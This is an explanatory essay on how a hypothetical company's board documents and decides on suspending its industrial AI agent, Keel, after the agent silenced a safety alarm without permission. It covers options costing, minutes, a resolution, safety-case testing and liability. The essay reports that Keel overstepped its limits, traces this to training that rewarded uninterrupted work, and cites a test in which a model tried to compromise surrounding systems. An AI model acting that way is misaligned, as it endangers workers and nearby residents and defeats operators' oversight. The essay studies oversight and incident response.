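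The sentence about safeguards matters because test conditions can change a result enormously. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. A director who saw only one of those rates would badly misjudge the danger either to customers or inside the company.

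Including the 10% can be useful, even though some engineers would leave it out because they cannot defend it as a measurement. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found it hard to put numbers on confidence in a safety argument, but they also found that making the estimates can improve the argument. At Ferrol, making the estimate requires Varga to explain why switching off direct control would remove only part of the risk, because the operators might still follow bad advice by hand.

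Varga may have used an AI system to draft the summary. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that such documents can look coherent without anyone understanding them. They propose, among other checks, having a person defend the argument without automated help. Ferrol's directors can do this by questioning Varga in the meeting.

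The authority and interests sheet, the shortest paper, quotes the charter clause that lets the board's safety committee suspend any product for up to 30 days, and the delegation that lets Adeyemi do so for up to 72 hours. It also lists one conflict of interest. Mr Bauer, one of the five members, owns about $3 million of shares in a company that sells a rival agent.

### The options paper

The committee can keep all of Keel off for 14 days, restore everything except direct control, or restore everything. An accident would cost $8 billion, so reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth $80 million.

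| Option for 14 days | Cost | Cut in the chance of an accident | Value of the cut | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of Keel off | $560 million ($40 million a day) | 9 points | $720 million | $160 million |
| Disable direct control only | $168 million ($12 million a day) | 5 points | $400 million | $232 million |
| The same, if it works badly | $168 million | 2 points | $160 million | –$8 million |
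| Restore everything | None | None | None | None |

Even the full halt leaves a 1% chance of an accident, because some machines still have settings that Keel changed before 1 June.

On the central estimates, the narrower step is better by $72 million. The full halt costs $392 million more and removes another 4 points of risk, which are worth only $320 million. But the result depends on how well the narrower step works. The two options tie if it cuts the chance of an accident by 4.1 points, and Varga's range for that figure is 2 to 6. The table therefore shows the directors that they should next check whether disabling direct control keeps Keel away from the machines. If an accident would cost more than $9.8 billion, the full halt is better even if the narrower step works as expected.

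Adeyemi's suspension will have cost about $90 million by the time the committee meets. The paper leaves this out because the company will have lost that money whichever option the committee chooses.

Finance should also mention the options it rejected and why. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that developers may need to return to an earlier model version that they know is safe. Ferrol could reinstall last year's Keel, but its engineers would need nine days to make it work with the plants' current software.

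The file needs this comparison because a stockholder's lawyer can do the same multiplication a year later. If Ferrol had kept all of Keel off and the directors had never seen the table, the lawyer could argue that they spent an extra $392 million without asking what it bought. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar lesson from nuclear power and recommends that the main US framework for AI risk require companies to document such trade-offs and the reasons for them.

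The directors may still choose the full halt, since the law asks them to be informed and not to follow a spreadsheet. Their reason should then address one of the figures. "Out of an abundance of caution" does not. This does:

> We are keeping all of Keel off because nobody has tested whether disabling direct control works at a real plant. If disabling direct control cuts the risk by less than about 4 points, the full halt is the better choice.

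### Changing whose losses count

A body like OpenAI's safety committee, which may consider only the mission, could not use this table. Deleting the cost column would not solve the problem, because almost any halt removes some risk. A committee that saw only the 9 points and the 5 points would always choose the longest and widest halt available.

The committee needs to count the halt's harm to people instead of its financial cost. Suppose the accident would kill 200 people. The full halt would then save 18 lives on average, and the narrower step would save 10. But 60 water utilities use Keel to detect contamination, and switching it off completely would cause an estimated 11 deaths, compared with one if only direct control is switched off. After subtracting those deaths, the full halt saves 7 lives and the narrower step saves 9. The committee therefore chooses the narrower step, as Ferrol's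 directors did, without weighing any revenue. It would have chosen the full halt if nobody had asked about the water utilities.

The finance department assumed that Ferrol would have to pay the whole $8 billion cost of an accident, but people who live near the plant might bear most of it, and some would never recover their losses. If Ferrol's own share were $2 billion, the full halt would cost the company $560 million and save it $180 million, while the narrower step would cost $168 million and save $100 million. Both would lose money, so restoring everything would look best for Ferrol, even though the accident would be just as bad.

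The options paper should therefore show the total harm as well as the company's share. Directors of an ordinary corporation would tie that total to the company's own interests, while those of a public benefit corporation can weigh it directly. The total should also include harm to customers, who lose production during a halt. If the full halt cost them $10 million a day more than the narrower step, that would count as another $140 million against the full halt.

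Someone injured in an accident would sue Ferrol for negligence, and the company's share of the harm would be a poor defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

### Advice, minutes and dissent

The committee gets two memos. In the first, Maria Solberg, an outside process-safety engineer, reports that the factories can safely run on manual control for two weeks, but that 11 water utilities have too few staff at night. She also states her qualifications and her earlier work for Ferrol, so that the directors can show why they relied on her. In the second memo, which is privileged, Ferrol's lawyers explain which customers' contracts require notice.

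The committee meets at 10:00 on 3 June. The central part of the minutes might read:

> Mr Bauer disclosed his shares and left at 10:04, before the discussion. Dr Varga presented his summary for 25 minutes. Ms Chen asked what would happen if operators followed Keel's advice by hand. Dr Varga said this accounted for most of the remaining risk, and that his figure of 5 points could be as low as 2. Mr Okafor wanted all of Keel off until someone had tested the restriction at a working plant. The others agreed to the test but not to having all of Keel off in the meantime.

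Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues would add a list of what the decision-maker does not understand. For each item, the decision-maker answers two questions: how well do I grasp this, and does my decision depend on grasping it? A gap that does not affect the decision can stay. A gap that does affect it has to be closed, or the decision-maker must explain why it is reasonable to trust somebody else. For Ferrol, two entries would do:

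> We do not know why Keel silenced the alarm. Today's decision does not depend on the reason, but the decision to restore direct control will. We cannot check the accident estimates ourselves. We trust Dr Varga's team because the three estimates were separate and he told us their limits.

Under the researchers' full method, the decision-maker also has to show that they can explain, predict, challenge and revise the safety argument, among other things, and justify making this decision rather than another. The researchers worked through the method in two scenarios but did not try the tests on decision-makers. No committee could complete it in two days, so the list of gaps is the part worth copying in an emergency.

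They also suggest questions for detecting an argument that is too neat, such as whether anyone has smoothed away an expert's dissent, or whether the argument works only because somebody drew the system's boundary too tightly. Ferrol could easily have made the second mistake. If Varga had treated Keel and the machines as the whole system and left out the operators, the narrower step would have looked much safer than it was.

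### A specimen resolution

> **Ferrol, Inc., Safety Committee, 3 June, 11:20 UTC**
>
> 1. The committee acts under section 4 of its charter.
> 2. It has read the incident note, evaluation summary, options paper and advice (attachments A to D). It finds that Keel silenced a safety alarm without permission and could do so again.
> 3. Management shall keep direct control off for all customers until noon on 17 June. It may restore Keel's other functions from noon today.
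> 4. The committee prefers this restriction to a full suspension because it expects the restriction to achieve more than half of the reduction in risk for less than a third of the cost.
> 5. Dr Varga shall test the restriction at a working plant by 18:00 on 5 June. If Keel reaches the machines by another route, or Dr Varga lowers his estimate below 4 points, management shall switch off all of Keel and the committee shall meet within 24 hours.
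> 6. The committee will meet on 16 June to decide whether Keel has passed the test in attachment E. If the committee has not decided by noon on 17 June, direct control stays off and the full board shall decide within two days.
>
> For: Chen, Haas, Lindgren. Against: Okafor, who prefers a full suspension. Absent because of a conflict: Bauer.

Clause 4 is worth keeping because it shows anyone who reads only this page that the committee considered a narrower step, and the reason for its choice. A cautious lawyer might still strike it out, since a resolution does not have to give reasons. A body with OpenAI's mission-only rule would replace the words about cost with words about the effect on the water utilities.

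Clause 5 turns Okafor's objection into a test with a deadline and a consequence, though he still votes against. On 5 June Varga finds no other route to the machines and keeps his estimate.

### Telling customers and switching it off

Ferrol phones the 11 understaffed water utilities first, then the other utilities and chemical plants, and emails everyone else. *Deployment Corrections* recommends sorting customers this way, starting with those whose safety depends on the model. The email explains that direct control will stay off until at least 17 June, which functions are coming back, and how to claim a credit. Ferrol logs the time of each call and email and puts the log in the file.

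An engineer also has to record that direct control is off. At noon, 894 of the 900 sites confirm it. The other six had lost their connection, and the engineer confirms the last of them at 15:40. Outsiders can rarely check such things. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 reports of AI incidents, each represented by one media article, and sorted the responses into categories that include restrictions, lawsuits and denial. They warn that a reported restriction does not establish that anyone carried it out or that it worked. With the log, Ferrol can at least prove that it carried out its restriction.

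The company also stops deleting old messages that day, because investigators can move quickly. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about five weeks after the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

### Switching it back on

Disabling direct control contains the problem but does not fix it. *Deployment Corrections* separates containment from remediation and calls for "an extremely high bar" before a developer redeploys a model that could cause a catastrophe. It also suggests including outsiders, such as auditors, in the testing.

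To restore direct control, Ferrol can use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper criticises much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI for arguing that a model is safe to release when the developer's tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, it points out, is safe because of the decisions engineers made while designing it, not because planes don't crash in tests. By that standard, Ferrol must explain what went wrong and what it changed, as well as show that Keel passes its tests.

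A safety claim is easier to test when it is a comparison. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes arguing that a system is "at least as safe as" something people already accept. The developer must justify the comparator, decide in advance how much worse the new system may be, and show with statistical confidence that it stays within that margin. Ferrol picks last year's version of Keel, which ran in the same plants without silencing an alarm. That version silenced an alarm, or advised someone to, three times in 3,000 simulated runs.

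The committee set the pass mark on 3 June, before anyone had a repaired version to defend. To pass, Keel must complete 3,000 runs without doing this once. A clean result would mean, with 95% confidence, that its true rate is at most about 0.1%, the rate last year's version showed.

| Claim | Evidence on 16 June | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have found the cause | Training had rewarded Keel for finishing work without interruptions, and the behaviour stopped after they removed that reward | There may be a second cause |
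| Keel can no longer silence an alarm | Ferrol's servers now block every command from Keel to an alarm | An operator could still do it on Keel's advice |
| Keel is at least as safe as last year's version | No failures in 3,000 runs | The runs were simulated, and none lasted longer than eight hours |

This was the second attempt. On 11 June the first repaired version silenced an alarm in its 212th run. That result stays in the file because a reader cannot judge a pass without knowing how many failures came before it. A version whose true failure rate was 0.1% would have about a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If Ferrol tried five such versions and kept only the last result, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one passed.

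The committee restores direct control at 20 plants on 17 June and at the rest on 20 June. If anyone else had to agree first, the resolution should have named them. *Deployment Corrections* recounts that regulators in five countries had to agree before AstraZeneca could resume a vaccine trial it had paused. Ferrol might find that an insurer or a plant inspector has a similar veto.

Some people dispute whether safety cases suit AI at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it an open question for such a fast-changing technology. Feakins and colleagues mention a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases damage people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues also use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Ferrol runs this risk because the people writing the case want their product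 back. The column of doubts helps a little, and so does asking Okafor, who voted against the narrower step, to read the draft first.

Ferrol should still review why nobody foresaw the problem, but the committee does not need that review to end the halt, so it can wait until July. The resumption record is more urgent and also has some value outside the company. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes records of recovery, reactivation or verified fixes among its indicators of the capacity to respond to AI incidents.

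### How well does the file hold up?

A stockholder who thinks Ferrol overreacted can point out that Adeyemi's suspension and the 14-day restriction cost about $260 million and that nobody was hurt. But a claim of gross negligence would be hard to sustain, because the board papers, which stockholders can usually inspect, show that the directors knew the cost and had compared it with the risk. The stockholder would do better to challenge the inputs, since the 10% figure came from three employees and the restriction loses $8 million at the bottom of Varga's range. This is a fair criticism of the decision but a weak legal claim, because the directors knew the range when they voted.

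If an accident had happened on 10 June, a different stockholder would have quoted Okafor. The committee could have pointed to the test it ordered in response, but that answer would have been much weaker if Varga had missed the deadline.

A customer would find a gap in Ferrol's file. Suppose a paint-tin factory with no dangerous processes lost $3 million of production because Ferrol disabled direct control there too, and the factory's lawyer asks why. *Deployment Corrections* describes letting approved users keep a feature while everyone else loses it, but nobody at Ferrol considered this. If a third of the lost revenue came from harmless sites like this one, sparing them would have saved $4 million a day, or $56 million in total. The contract may still let Ferrol suspend the feature. But the stockholder can also use this omission against Ferrol, because the options paper left out what may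 have been the best option.

The customer also has to decide whether to switch direct control back on, and for that it needs at least an outline of the safety case for Keel. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that business customers of advanced AI would benefit from such documents, but that developers do not currently provide them. Ferrol's one-page table contains nothing secret, so Ferrol could send it to every plant.

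A Delaware judge reviewing the directors' conduct would probably be satisfied with this file. It is weakest in front of a jury, in a negligence suit by an injured worker. The worker's lawyer could show the jury the options paper and point out that Ferrol accepted a 5% chance of a disaster instead of 1% to save $392 million. Ferrol could answer that it had valued the extra 4 points of risk at only $320 million, which is logical but may sound terrible to jurors who have just heard from the victim. Leaving the calculation out of the file would not help much, because the lawyer could rebuild it from the finance and engineering emails, and the directors would then have no evidence that they had thought about the workers at all. Counting injuries and deaths separately from money in the paper, as the mission-only version does, would help more.
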